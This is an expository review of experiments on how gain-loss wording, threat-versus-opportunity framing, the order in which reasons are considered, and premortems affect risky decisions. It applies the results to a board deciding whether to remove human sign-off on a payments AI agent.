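In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even when the options included the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running the experiment with "exactly" in his classes every year. Among 250 students in the two most recent years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 people die. Some readers may well understand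 the numbers as Mandel suggests, but that can't account for most of the effect.

### What happens when the description is complete

The disease problem states both the good and the bad outcome of the gamble, but only one side of the sure programme, either the 200 people saved or the 400 who die. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, wrote versions in which each option stated the good side, the bad side or both, and compared all 81 possible pairings of a gain version with a loss version. Some pairings enlarged the framing effect, some removed it and some reversed it. Prospect theory does not predict this variation, because the outcomes are the same in every version.

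A complete gain version says that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved. Earlier studies had suggested that the framing effect disappears when both options are described completely in both wordings. DeKay and Dou (2024) found that it was half its standard size, but their result rested on only 97 people. DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 participants who matched the American population on age, income and other characteristics. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026) reports that the smaller effect was still there among the 477 who saw complete descriptions.

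A finance director who writes that sign-off "saves $1.0m of a possible $1.5m and gives up the other $0.5m" will probably weaken the effect of the wording but not remove it, because a complete description can still emphasise either savings or shortfalls.

Describing an outcome as both a gain and a loss may not be neutral either. When Druckman gave participants a disease problem whose sure option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 deaths, their choices split almost evenly. But when Gaines tested a mixed version, more participants chose the sure option than in either of the one-sided versions.

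### People with responsibility

The wording also sways people with experience of such decisions, including the physicians in the lung cancer example. Gaines recounts Kahneman's recollection that Tversky obtained the disease result with public-health officials, who met the news of their inconsistency with "embarrassed silence". The effect also persists when ordinary participants imagine themselves in positions of authority. *Education and Decision-Making*, a Chinese study that used a scenario with 6,000 lives at stake, found a gap of 17 points between the two wordings when participants imagined being a medical worker and 20 points when they imagined being president.

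The most direct evidence on leaders comes from four experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, reported in Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025). Three gave professionals problems from their own kind of work, and the fourth used a general sample of employees and leaders. Every participant answered both the gain and the loss version, in random order, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

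| Participants | Problem | Average, gain wording | Average, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers at a trade union | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 237 municipal staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 239 hospital staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| 590 employees and leaders from various organisations | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

The loss wording made the risky plan more appealing in all four experiments. Each difference was statistically significant but small, less than a fifth of the typical spread between individuals. Mayiwar's Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, was inconclusive for each individual experiment. On the scale, 5 means no preference, so the average participant leaned towards the safe plan under both wordings. A shift of this size would change the decisions only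 of people who were already nearly indifferent.

The general sample shifted by about as much as the leaders did, so the small differences don't show that professionals resist framing better than students do. A more likely reason for them is that everyone saw both versions, one after the other, and many people will have noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent. The design can't separate this from the effect of the new scenarios. The framing effect still appeared when people read both wordings.

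Boards also decide about other people's money, which might make them less sensitive to framing. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. In financial decisions, however, people choosing for others were less cautious over gains and less inclined to gamble over losses, so the framing effect was weaker. Mayiwar asked some of his participants to decide for a client or a colleague and did not find a weaker framing effect, though he notes that his experiments were too small to detect a partial reduction.

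*Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* repeated established experiments on framing and on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, with managers from the public and private sectors. Despite public organisations' reputation for timidity, their managers were no more averse to risk or attached to the status quo than private managers, and under some conditions they may have been less so. If a government agency restricts an AI system more tightly than a company would, its rules and duties are a more likely reason than its managers' temperament.

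### Numeracy and having to justify a choice

In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) gave 108 students five problems modelled on the disease problem and a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use probabilities and other numbers. Across all five problems, numeracy made no significant difference to the framing effect, although more numerate people might be expected to convert "200 saved" into "400 deaths" and so ignore the wording. In the three problems where the wording mattered most, the more numerate students showed a slightly smaller effect, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

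Numeracy did change how the students arrived at their choices. When they rated the sure option by itself, the less numerate rated it much higher in the positive wording than in the negative (0.73 against −0.54, on a scale from −3 to +3), while the more numerate students' ratings hardly differed (0.35 against −0.05). The more numerate students' choices followed almost entirely from their ratings of the two options, but among the less numerate the wording had a large additional effect. Numeracy may therefore protect readers from the effect of wording more when a memo describes a single figure, such as an agent's error rate, than when it asks them to choose between a safe and a risky plan.

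In two of the same experiment's five problems, the gamble was better on average than the sure option, and the wording had no significant effect in those two. Removing sign-off is also the better option on average in the payments decision, so the wording may have little effect there too. This is a hint at most, because it comes from only two problems and 108 students, and DeKay's first metastudy, which also included options of unequal value, found that the framing effect generalised well.

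Organisations often ask managers to justify their decisions in writing, which may reduce bias. Mayiwar cites Tetlock's accountability theory, according to which people who expect to explain themselves are often more resistant to common biases. Some framing experiments have also found a smaller effect when participants had to deliberate before choosing. But Mayiwar didn't ask his participants to justify anything, so his results provide no evidence on whether doing so helps leaders.

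The remedy could also fail. Mayiwar describes research by Dorison and Heller in which people placed more trust in decision-makers who responded to framing, and thought them more effective leaders. A manager who must explain a decision to such an audience has a motive to go along with the frame. The rule would also have to apply to both options. If the payments firm required a written case for removing sign-off but not for keeping it, the rule would shift the burden of proof as well as encourage careful thought.

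### How far the results carry over to AI decisions

In the disease problem, participants know that the gamble succeeds one time in three. Nobody knows the corresponding probability for a new AI agent, but the main danger may be a rare failure. DeKay's metastudies found a smaller framing effect at extreme probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, than at moderate ones, and *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* presents further evidence of this. Gain-loss wording may therefore influence a board that worries about a one-in-a-hundred disaster less than the average framing effect suggests.

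An organisation may also learn about an agent by watching it work. Kühberger reviewed three studies in which participants learned the outcomes of the disease programmes by drawing samples instead of reading the probabilities. The framing effect shrank in one study, persisted but was somewhat weaker in another, and reversed in the third. He argues that all three misrepresent the problem because each draw showed a summary such as "200 people saved", as if the same epidemic kept happening. In his view, each draw should have shown the fate of one person.

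He finds a better model in research on animals, where experimenters can't use words to set the reference point. In one experiment, starlings got used to receiving either one food pellet or seven. They then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets is a gain to a bird that expects one and a loss to a bird that expects seven, and the starlings' choices differed much as people's do. By analogy, a firm's results over the past few years may affect its reference point more than the first paragraph of a memo does.

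Most of these choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them once, alone and without further information. *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* reports reversals with both real and imagined money, so the effect does not depend on the stakes being hypothetical. But unlike a board, participants given the disease problem could not discuss the options, ask for more data or approve a six-month trial like the one in the conditional memo.

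Finally, the standard experiments include an option with a guaranteed result, and AI decisions rarely do. The payments example treats the $1.0m saving under sign-off as certain, but in practice clerks miss forged invoices and savings vary from year to year. The lack of a safe option doesn't protect a board from the effects of gain-loss wording, and may leave it more exposed. *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options* tested 2,586 participants on 15 combinations of options, including pairs in which neither result was certain, and found significant framing effects in almost all 15 combinations. In DeKay's metastudies, the effect was up to twice as large when the sure option became slightly risky, although prospect theory predicts it should shrink.

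## Experiments that describe a business choice as a threat or an opportunity

In *Perspectives, Perception, and Risk-Taking Behavior*, Highhouse and Yüce (1996) found that people in a loss situation often see the risky option as an opportunity. A board that measures the payments agent against its budget might see removing sign-off as an opportunity too.

Management scholars had long held that organisations take more risks when they see opportunities than when they see threats. This seems to contradict prospect theory, in which people gamble to escape losses. Highhouse and Yüce argued that a threat and a loss are different things. Their participants took risks when the wording stressed opportunities and avoided them when it stressed threats, the reverse of the pattern in the disease problem, as Wang and Xin recount in *Social-Organizational Knowledge and Managerial Decision-Making*. But their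 gain problem concerned a joint venture and their loss problem a lawsuit, so any differences between the two might have come from the subject matter.

### The joint-venture memo

Xie and Wang (2003) used a joint venture scenario throughout. They asked 142 students at two universities in Beijing to imagine that they were a company's new vice-president and had to decide alone whether to compete with another firm or team up with it. The result of teaming up was certain, while competing had a one-in-three chance of winning a large market share and a two-in-three chance of winning a small one.

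| Situation | Team up | Compete, large share | Compete, small share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 14% return | 22% return | 10% return |
| Loss | 14% loss | 10% loss | 22% loss |

The opportunity memo described a 1 in 3 chance of a large share as high, and the threat memo described a 2 in 3 chance of a small share as high. Each student read one of the four combinations of situation and wording.

| Share choosing to compete | Opportunity wording | Threat wording |
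|---|---|---|
| Gain situation | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Loss situation | 59.5% | 30.6% |

Threat wording halved the share of students who took the risk in the loss situation (p = .013) but made no difference in the gain situation. The overall effect of wording was not statistically significant (p = .075), nor was the difference in its effect between the two situations. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that threat wording can make people cautious when they face losses, but it doesn't establish that wording has no effect when they face gains.

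The two memos are not quite equivalent. One chance in three is not high by most standards, so a vice-president who reads that it is high may conclude that the team investigating the project is confident. The students may have been responding to that apparent confidence, which Sher and McKenzie would count as information.

The students also took more risks in the gain situation than in the loss situation, contrary to prospect theory, but the figures in the memo could explain this more simply. In the gain situation, competing and teaming up both return 14% on average. In the loss situation, as Wang and Xin print it, competing loses 18% on average and teaming up loses 14%, so anyone who worked out the averages had a reason to avoid the gamble of competing. This flaw doesn't affect the comparison between the two wordings, because both loss memos contained the same figures.

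Xie and Wang also asked the students how well ten descriptions fitted the decision, including "You have control" and "Your actions constrained". Students saw more opportunity in the gain situation, where they also took more risks. The researchers concluded that situation and wording affect choices by changing how risky the options seem. In *Perceived risk attitudes* (1997), Weber and Milliman had examined risky choices in general, asking whether people who choose differently in different situations have changed their appetite for risk or their view of how much risk there is. Wang and Xin cite the paper as evidence that perceived risk is the last step before the choice. If that is right, a threat memo could make a board keep sign-off without making its members more averse to risk.

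The results may also depend on where the students lived. Brumagim and Wu (2005), in *An Examination of Cross‐cultural Differences in Attitudes Towards Risk*, tested 948 people in China and 318 American students, and the Chinese participants did not show the pattern that prospect theory predicts. But other Chinese samples have shown the usual effect in the disease problem, at least when 6,000 lives were at stake.

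### The same memos, read by executives

Wang and Xin later gave similar memos to 127 senior Chinese executives on executive MBA courses and 172 first-year business students in Hong Kong. Some read about the joint venture, and others read about a lawsuit that the company could settle for a fixed sum or take to court, at the risk of losing far more. The opportunity version gave the chance of success, and the threat version gave the chance of failure.

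| Share choosing the risky option | Opportunity wording | Threat wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students, joint venture | 35.7% | 73.8% |
| Students, lawsuit | 40.5% | 89.1% |
| Executives, joint venture | 32.4% | 17.2% |
| Executives, lawsuit | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The students gambled far more under threat wording. Xie and Wang found the opposite in Beijing, with smaller differences between the wordings. Wang and Xin don't discuss the direction of their result. They treat it as an ordinary framing effect and focus on the contrast with the executives, whose choices did not differ significantly between the two wordings. These results are a serious problem for any general claim that threat wording produces caution. Both experiments used nearly the same joint-venture scenario, so a difference in topic can't easily explain the reversal.

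Wang and Xin overstate their result when they conclude that experience in organisations makes executives immune to wording. The executives did respond differently from the students, but each group of executives had only about 30 members. In the joint venture, about half as many executives took the risk under threat wording as under opportunity wording, and with groups this small, that gap could be chance or a real effect. The executives also differed from the first-year students in age and wealth as well as experience, and they were more cautious overall, with 68.5% choosing the safe option against 39.5% of students.

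### Threats from the market

In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) gave 150 members of the American public six business scenarios each, from different industries. In every scenario, a company faced an outside change in the law, demand or competition and could respond with an innovation or carry on as before. Each participant saw three of the changes described as threats and three as opportunities.

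Participants chose to innovate in 72% of the opportunity cases and 65% of the threat cases, a small but statistically significant difference. In a second experiment, with 150 new participants (one was excluded), the researchers added a question just before each choice about how much people would regret a failed innovation. The gap was wider, with participants choosing to innovate in 77% of the opportunity cases and 58% of the threat cases.

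Zürn and colleagues call this retreat to routine under threat "threat rigidity" and treat it as a bias. But the threat and opportunity versions described different events. A company whose customers are leaving may have less to gain from a new product than one whose market is growing, and people who take that into account aren't being inconsistent. The participants also had little experience of such decisions. The researchers expect managers to be less willing to innovate overall, but see no reason why the difference between threats and opportunities should disappear.

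### Which option looks riskier

Zürn and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their result with prospect theory. Suppose E is the effect of the market change on a company. If the company carries on as before, its result is E. If it innovates, its result is E + I − c, where I is what the innovation brings in and c is its cost. The share of the total uncertainty that comes from innovating is then:

> Var(I) ÷ (Var(E) + Var(I))

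Var, the variance, measures how widely the possible results spread. If the innovation and the market change each have a variance of 4, innovating accounts for half the uncertainty. If the change is a threat whose effects are harder to predict, with a variance of 12, innovating accounts for only a quarter. Innovation then looks less risky relative to carrying on, so people who want to gamble because they expect losses have less reason to innovate, since carrying on is also a gamble.

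To test this, the researchers asked participants in the first experiment which option had the more uncertain outcome. Participants named innovation in 74% of opportunity cases and 66% of threat cases. The difference is in the predicted direction, but participants still saw innovation as riskier in two-thirds of the threat cases, and in those cases prospect theory would predict more innovation under threat. The formula also can't make innovation the safer option, because it treats the market change and the innovation as independent, so innovating always adds uncertainty. But a company that bought a fraud-detection system because forged invoices were becoming more common might reduce its total uncertainty.

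How risky an option seems also depends on what people compare it with. IESE, a business school, gives the example of someone who sees founding a company as the normal career and is considering a salaried job at a bank. The salary looks comforting if the start-up would have failed and meagre if it would have succeeded, so the safe job seems like a gamble. A board that saw unsupervised payment as normal could view sign-off in the same way. Keeping sign-off leaves the firm $0.5m worse off than removing it if the agent works, and $3.0m better off if the agent fails.

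### Anticipated regret

People usually expect to regret a failure more if they caused it by acting than if they let it happen. Zürn and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can imagine the alternative. A manager whose new product fails can picture the old one still on sale more easily than a manager whose old product declines can picture a replacement that never existed. When the choice is described as a threat, loss aversion should increase the regret people expect from a failed innovation, and so make them more reluctant to leave the status quo.

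In the second experiment, participants expected more regret over a failed innovation when the choice was described as a threat, while the pride they expected from a successful one hardly changed. Those who expected more regret were also less likely to innovate. But regret explains very little of the effect. Accounting for it in the researchers' model changed the threat coefficient from −0.926 to −0.901, a reduction of less than 3%. The researchers asked only about regret after innovating, so the experiment can't show whether threats widen the gap between regretting action and regretting inaction.

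The larger effect in the second experiment might mean that thinking about regret makes people more cautious under threat, as Zürn and colleagues suggest. However, they did not randomly assign participants to the experiment that asked about regret or the one that didn't. The second experiment also asked about pride and dropped the earlier question about uncertainty. The share of participants who innovated in opportunity cases rose from 72% to 77%, which is hard to explain by fear of regret. Thinking about pride is at least as plausible a cause.

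Zürn and colleagues advise picturing the innovation in detail, even if the company may reject it, though they did not test whether this helps. In the payments firm, the director could describe an ordinary month without sign-off, including which invoices the agent would pay, what the clerks would do instead, and how the firm would notice an error. The board could then compare two concrete futures.

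### Experiments with managers

Some of the evidence from working managers also conflicts with prospect theory. Pablo (1997), in *Reconciling predictions of decision making under risk*, gave managers from 58 oil-industry organisations hypothetical business decisions with large gains and losses. Both the framing of the problem and the managers' general tendency to take risks predicted their choices, but the choices did not fit prospect theory. Pablo traced the tendency to take risks partly to managers' past experience.

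*Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) analysed the responses of 95 managers in Norwegian firms. The managers picked external developments that their firms had faced, such as new technology or stronger competition, and then decided how many changes to make to their business model, for example by adjusting prices or reorganising. On average, they made 4.76 changes when the scenario involved gains and 3.45 when it involved losses.

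The study presents this as support for threat rigidity over prospect theory. But its scenarios had different payoffs, and the losses didn't mirror the gains. In the mildest scenario, changing nothing gained a firm 50 units for certain, while making changes gained 80 on average. In the harshest, changing nothing lost 50 units and making changes lost 125 on average. A manager who felt neither threat nor opportunity and just compared the averages would have made changes in the first case and none in the second. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fear, and it fits the simpler explanation that managers make fewer changes when change has a worse average payoff than doing nothing.

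The experiment closest to a decision about new technology kept the facts constant and varied a manager's tone. In *Are Managers Motivated to Explore*, Ahmadi, Khanagha and colleagues (2017) recruited 142 product managers at a large telecoms company, of whom 122 finished. Participants read a simple or complex version of a case about moving products to cloud computing, then watched one of two videos of a manager commenting on it. The manager spoke of ideals, growth, gains and opportunities in one video, and of duties, stability, losses and threats in the other. Participants then rated how far they would explore, for instance by redesigning a product's architecture rather than adapting it step by step.

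The full results appear in Ahmadi (2019), *A motivational perspective to decision-making and behavior in organizations*. The opportunity video had no detectable effect on the managers' average exploration score (a change of −0.09, with a standard error of 0.21). In a second experiment with 137 master's students, it raised the score by 0.59, roughly half the typical spread between individuals. Ahmadi suggests that the managers may have responded differently because years at work had already shaped their outlook, or because their company's culture had affected them.

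The video did matter to some managers. Two weeks earlier, all the managers had completed a questionnaire that scored their promotion focus (on advancement) and prevention focus (on security). After the threat video, managers scored about 0.60 lower on exploration for each extra point on the prevention scale, compared with about 0.13 lower after the opportunity video. The students showed a similar pattern. Managers with a strong promotion focus responded more to the opportunity video, but only when the case was complex.

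Framing can therefore affect the most cautious members of a board even when its average effect is zero. In an article for Rotterdam School of Management (2017), Ahmadi advises executives to have someone who cares about growth explore a new technology, and to prefer a more security-minded manager where reliability matters. For the payments firm, who evaluates the agent may matter more than the tone of the memo.

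The case had a much larger effect than the video. Managers who read the complex version scored 1.52 points higher on exploration. That version mentioned new suppliers and consequences for the whole business model, which may have led managers to think small adjustments wouldn't be enough. When Ahmadi rewrote it for the students to avoid steering them, the difference fell to about 0.5.

### Which option carries the threat

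The simplest way to reconcile these experiments with the disease problem is to suppose that people avoid whichever option the wording makes look bad. In the deaths version, 400 people die under the sure programme, so readers favour the gamble. Xie and Wang stress in their threat memo that competing will probably fail, so readers favour the sure result.

| Experiment | What the wording makes look bad | Expected response | Actual response |
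|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, deaths wording | The sure programme | More gambling | More gambling |
| Xie and Wang, loss situation | Competing, the risky option | Less gambling | Less gambling |
| Xie and Wang, gain situation | Competing, the risky option | Less gambling | No difference |
| Wang and Xin, students | The risky option | Less gambling | More gambling |
| Zürn and colleagues | The market, and so standing still | More innovation | Less innovation |

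The label explains the clash it was meant to explain, but it fails in the other three rows. The failure in the last row matters most for decisions about AI. If a finance director writes that "a competitor has cut its costs by removing sign-off", sign-off looks dangerous, and the label predicts that the board will remove it. But in the experiments by Zürn and colleagues, threats of this kind made people less willing to change. Threat rigidity predicts that reluctance, although the participants read about different events and may have had good reasons to be reluctant.

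The evidence is also weakest for the people who make such decisions. Threat wording had no clear overall effect on the senior executives or the product managers. The effects were clearest among students and the general public, but those among students went in opposite directions.

The writer of a memo also can't fully control whether readers see an option as a threat or an opportunity. Highhouse and colleagues (1996), in *Contrast Effects on Strategic-Issue Framing*, asked 176 people to read about several clear business threats or several clear opportunities before they described an ambiguous issue. Only those who had read about opportunities saw the issue as a threat. The effect appeared again with 185 people who read only one earlier scenario, and in a third experiment, with 72 people, it extended to intentions and behaviour. A board that has just approved two very promising projects may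 therefore see the payments agent as a threat, even if the director's memo calls it an opportunity.

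## Experiments that change whether risks or benefits come first

A board could spend half an hour on a payments agent's possible errors and then half an hour on its expected savings, or do the reverse. Query theory predicts that the side the board considers first will have an advantage. Researchers have tested this by having people write down their reasons in a set order before they choose.

### Reversing the order of reasons

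When Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had owners and buyers list their reasons in the reverse of their usual order, the endowment effect (owners asking more for an object than buyers will pay) disappeared.

Weber, Johnson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (2007), tested whether order also affects patience. They offered some volunteers a $50 gift certificate that day, with the option of waiting three months for a larger one. They offered others a $75 certificate in three months, with the option of taking a smaller one that day. Only one volunteer, chosen at random in advance, would receive a certificate. Both groups were choosing between a smaller certificate now and a larger one later, but people usually demand much more for waiting than they will give up to get something early.

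The researchers measured patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received in a year:

> discount factor = (amount today ÷ equally attractive amount in three months)^4

Raising the factor to the fourth power converts it from a quarterly to an annual figure, and a factor of 1 would mean that people don't mind waiting. In the first experiment, 176 volunteers wrote down their thoughts before choosing. The factor averaged .34 among people deciding whether to wait and .57 among people deciding whether to hurry. Those deciding whether to wait also thought earlier and more often of reasons to take the money immediately (39% of their thoughts, against 28% in the other group). But these differences in thinking accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in patience.

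In the second experiment, 112 new volunteers listed reasons for each certificate in an order the researchers set. People usually start with reasons for the certificate they already expect.

| Order of reasons | Discount factor, deciding whether to wait | Discount factor, deciding whether to hurry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | .28 | .63 | .35 |
| Reversed | .41 | .48 | .07 |

Reversing the order removed about four-fifths of the gap, and the rest was not statistically significant. Someone with the average discount factor of .28 would want about $69 in three months instead of $50 today, while someone with a factor of .41 would accept about $62. The four-fifths figure is rough because the four groups averaged fewer than 30 people each.

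The volunteers might have chosen first and then written down reasons that justified their choice, so Weber and colleagues ran a third experiment in which 89 people chose without listing any reasons. Half of them then sorted short sentences by whether each came from a decision like theirs, a task meant to reveal which reasons were fresh in memory. The results supported the theory. *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011) extended the research to losses. The difference between delaying and speeding up depended on whether people stood to gain or lose, but it no longer did when the order of reasons was reversed.

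Reversing the order only brought the two sides roughly level. Weber and colleagues suggest that people had already silently asked themselves the usual question first. If members of the payments board likewise start with reasons to keep sign-off, a risk-first agenda would only reinforce that habit, while one that opened with the savings would work against it. If the result carries over, opening with the savings would weaken the existing procedure's advantage without making members prefer the agent.

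### When people resist the order

In experiments on carbon fees, 898 Americans chose between identical products, one of which cost more because it included a fee for reducing carbon dioxide. Some read that the fee was a "tax" and others that it was an "offset". In one experiment, 337 people chose between two airline tickets after reading explanations that differed only in that word.

| Party | Chose the dearer ticket, "offset" | Chose the dearer ticket, "tax" | Effect size (d) |
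|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Independents | 63% | 37% | 0.53 |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% | 0.68 |

Republicans who read "tax" tended to think first of reasons for buying the cheaper ticket. In a further experiment with 316 people, the researchers set the order of reasons. The parties again differed over the "tax" when participants used the order that came naturally to them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used the reverse order.

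However, only 46% of the Republicans who were supposed to begin with reasons for the taxed ticket did so. Many started with objections to it instead. The main comparison left out people who ignored the instructions, so the Republicans who remained in this group may have been those who disliked the tax less from the start and could readily think of reasons to pay it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Weber's that order itself changes choices. The failure to follow instructions also suggests that a chair can't always control the order in which directors consider risks and benefits. A director who distrusts the payments agent may use the agenda item on savings to talk about forged invoices.

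### The first word or the last

Research on politics suggests the opposite. Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2017) describe earlier studies in which people tended to respond to the current frame, even if they had previously seen a different one. The first frame continued to influence people mainly when they had heard it repeatedly.

The results may differ because participants in the query-theory experiments searched their own memories for reasons, while those in the political experiments read or heard someone else's message. Boards do both. The opening question may have the most influence if the directors start by saying what they think, but if they listen to the head of fraud prevention and then to the head of finance, the second speaker may influence them most. A chair who puts risks first therefore can't assume that risks will dominate the decision.

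### How news about benefits changes the risk people see

A memo about a technology's risks can also affect what readers believe about its benefits. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), 219 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text on each technology that covered either its risks or its benefits, and rated both again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the government's close supervision of the plants. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no new information about benefits.

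Many individuals did not follow this pattern. Across 657 attempts, the text moved its target rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. It found the same overall pattern, with one exception.

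| What people read | What they rated again | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits | Down | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks | Up | −0.14 |

Learning that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. In the original experiment, two of the three texts about low benefits also failed to raise perceived risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may know that a technology with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would not tolerate it. Neither study showed that feelings caused the changes. Readers may have drawn conclusions from what they read, for example that a government would not take so much trouble over a technology of little use.

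These results suggest that a frightening description of fraud would probably lower the payments board's estimate of the savings more than an attractive description of the savings would lower its estimate of the risk. But the participants read about only one side, so the experiments are better evidence about a memo that leaves out the benefits than about one that presents them after the risks. Efendic and colleagues also had some people read about both sides, but excluded them because that design could not show how information about one side affected judgements of the other.

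Time pressure may strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 students rated 23 technologies and activities, from cars to chemical plants, and some had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For a typical item, the correlation between ratings of risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. A board that discusses the agent in the last few minutes of a long meeting may therefore rely more on a general impression of it, although a few minutes allow much more thought than five seconds.

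### The premortem

A premortem is a structured way of putting risk first. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a project premortem*, published in Harvard Business Review in 2007. After the team hears the plan, the leader tells them to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are listed, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Klein argued that projects often fail because people with doubts don't like to voice them during planning. A premortem makes finding faults the team's task, so members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

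The idea comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People in its experiments gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened than when they imagined it might happen. Klein reported this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons. A board that used to think of ten ways the agent could fail might now think of thirteen, but the extra three could all be far-fetched.

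#### Confidence

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) later tested the whole premortem method. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem.

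If the payments board stops after listing how the agent could fail, the exercise will probably favour keeping sign-off. But given the later rise, directors who go on to plan test invoices and a payment limit may end up more comfortable with removing sign-off than they were halfway through.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagining failure with imagining success, which is close to comparing a risk-first with an opportunity-first discussion. They gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed (a premortem) lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large (d = 0.81), but estimates from so few people are unreliable. Imagining success did not differ significantly from the unrelated task, perhaps because people already expect plans to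 work. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group premortems lowered confidence no more than individual ones.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The payments agent has a 90% chance of getting through the year without the large loss. Suppose the board correctly believes this, and a vivid premortem lowers its estimate to 80%. Removing sign-off now seems worth $0.80m instead of $1.15m, so the board keeps sign-off and gives up $0.15m a year on average. A board that began with an estimate of 99% would benefit from the same exercise. An experiment on a hypothetical plan can't show which of these boards its participants resemble, because the plan has no known chance of success.

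#### Better plans

Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes, tested whether premortems improve plans more than ordinary brainstorming does. After training in one of the two methods, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed more effective changes, and did better at spotting dangers that the people in charge of the real historical project had missed.

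These participants resemble an organisation's decision-makers more closely than students do, and the panel judged quality as well as quantity. But 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, and nobody carried out the improved plans.

In Peabody's master's thesis, *Improving Planning* (2017), army cadets carried out the plans they made. Working in teams, 52 cadets completed six short field exercises, half after a premortem and half after a standard military review. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish.

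The thesis also compared the premortem with asking people to describe a worst case, which puts risk first but doesn't ask them to imagine that the plan has already failed. In an experiment with 72 people evaluating their own groups' plans for an engineering task, both methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In another, with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Some of the premortem's benefit may therefore come from asking what could go wrong, which many organisations already do.

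#### Blame and action

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they explained an imagined failure. Others explained an imagined success, explained an outcome that could be good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, particularly compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame the failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. It did not affect whether they then did anything to improve their results.

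Sports fans predicting a basketball game have little control over it, so the blame may have been partly realistic. That explanation fits the health goals and anagrams less well. The payments board could make the same mistake by listing clever criminals and a careless software vendor but leaving out its own failure to check the agent's records. The chair could ask for at least one cause that the firm controls and assign someone to deal with each main cause. The finding of no difference in action also conflicts with the encouraging results from the managers and cadets, who worked in teams on shared plans and had a clear next step. That may be why the exercise was more useful to them.

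### Using the evidence in a meeting

The order of an agenda is most likely to change which reasons people think of and how confident they feel. It may also change the decision when directors have no settled view and the options are close. The best estimate of the size of the effect, the four-fifths reduction in Weber's experiment, comes from people who wrote their reasons alone. Order might matter less in a meeting, where a colleague could raise a consideration that others had forgotten.

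To reduce the effect of order, a firm could ask directors to write down their reasons before the meeting, with half the directors starting with the dangers of removing sign-off and half with the benefits. It could also hold a premortem on each option. Directors would imagine in one that the agent had paid a fraudster $2.0m, and in the other that the firm had kept sign-off for a year and lost business to a cheaper competitor. If the firm holds a premortem only on the proposal, directors consider only the danger of acting, which favours whatever the firm does now.

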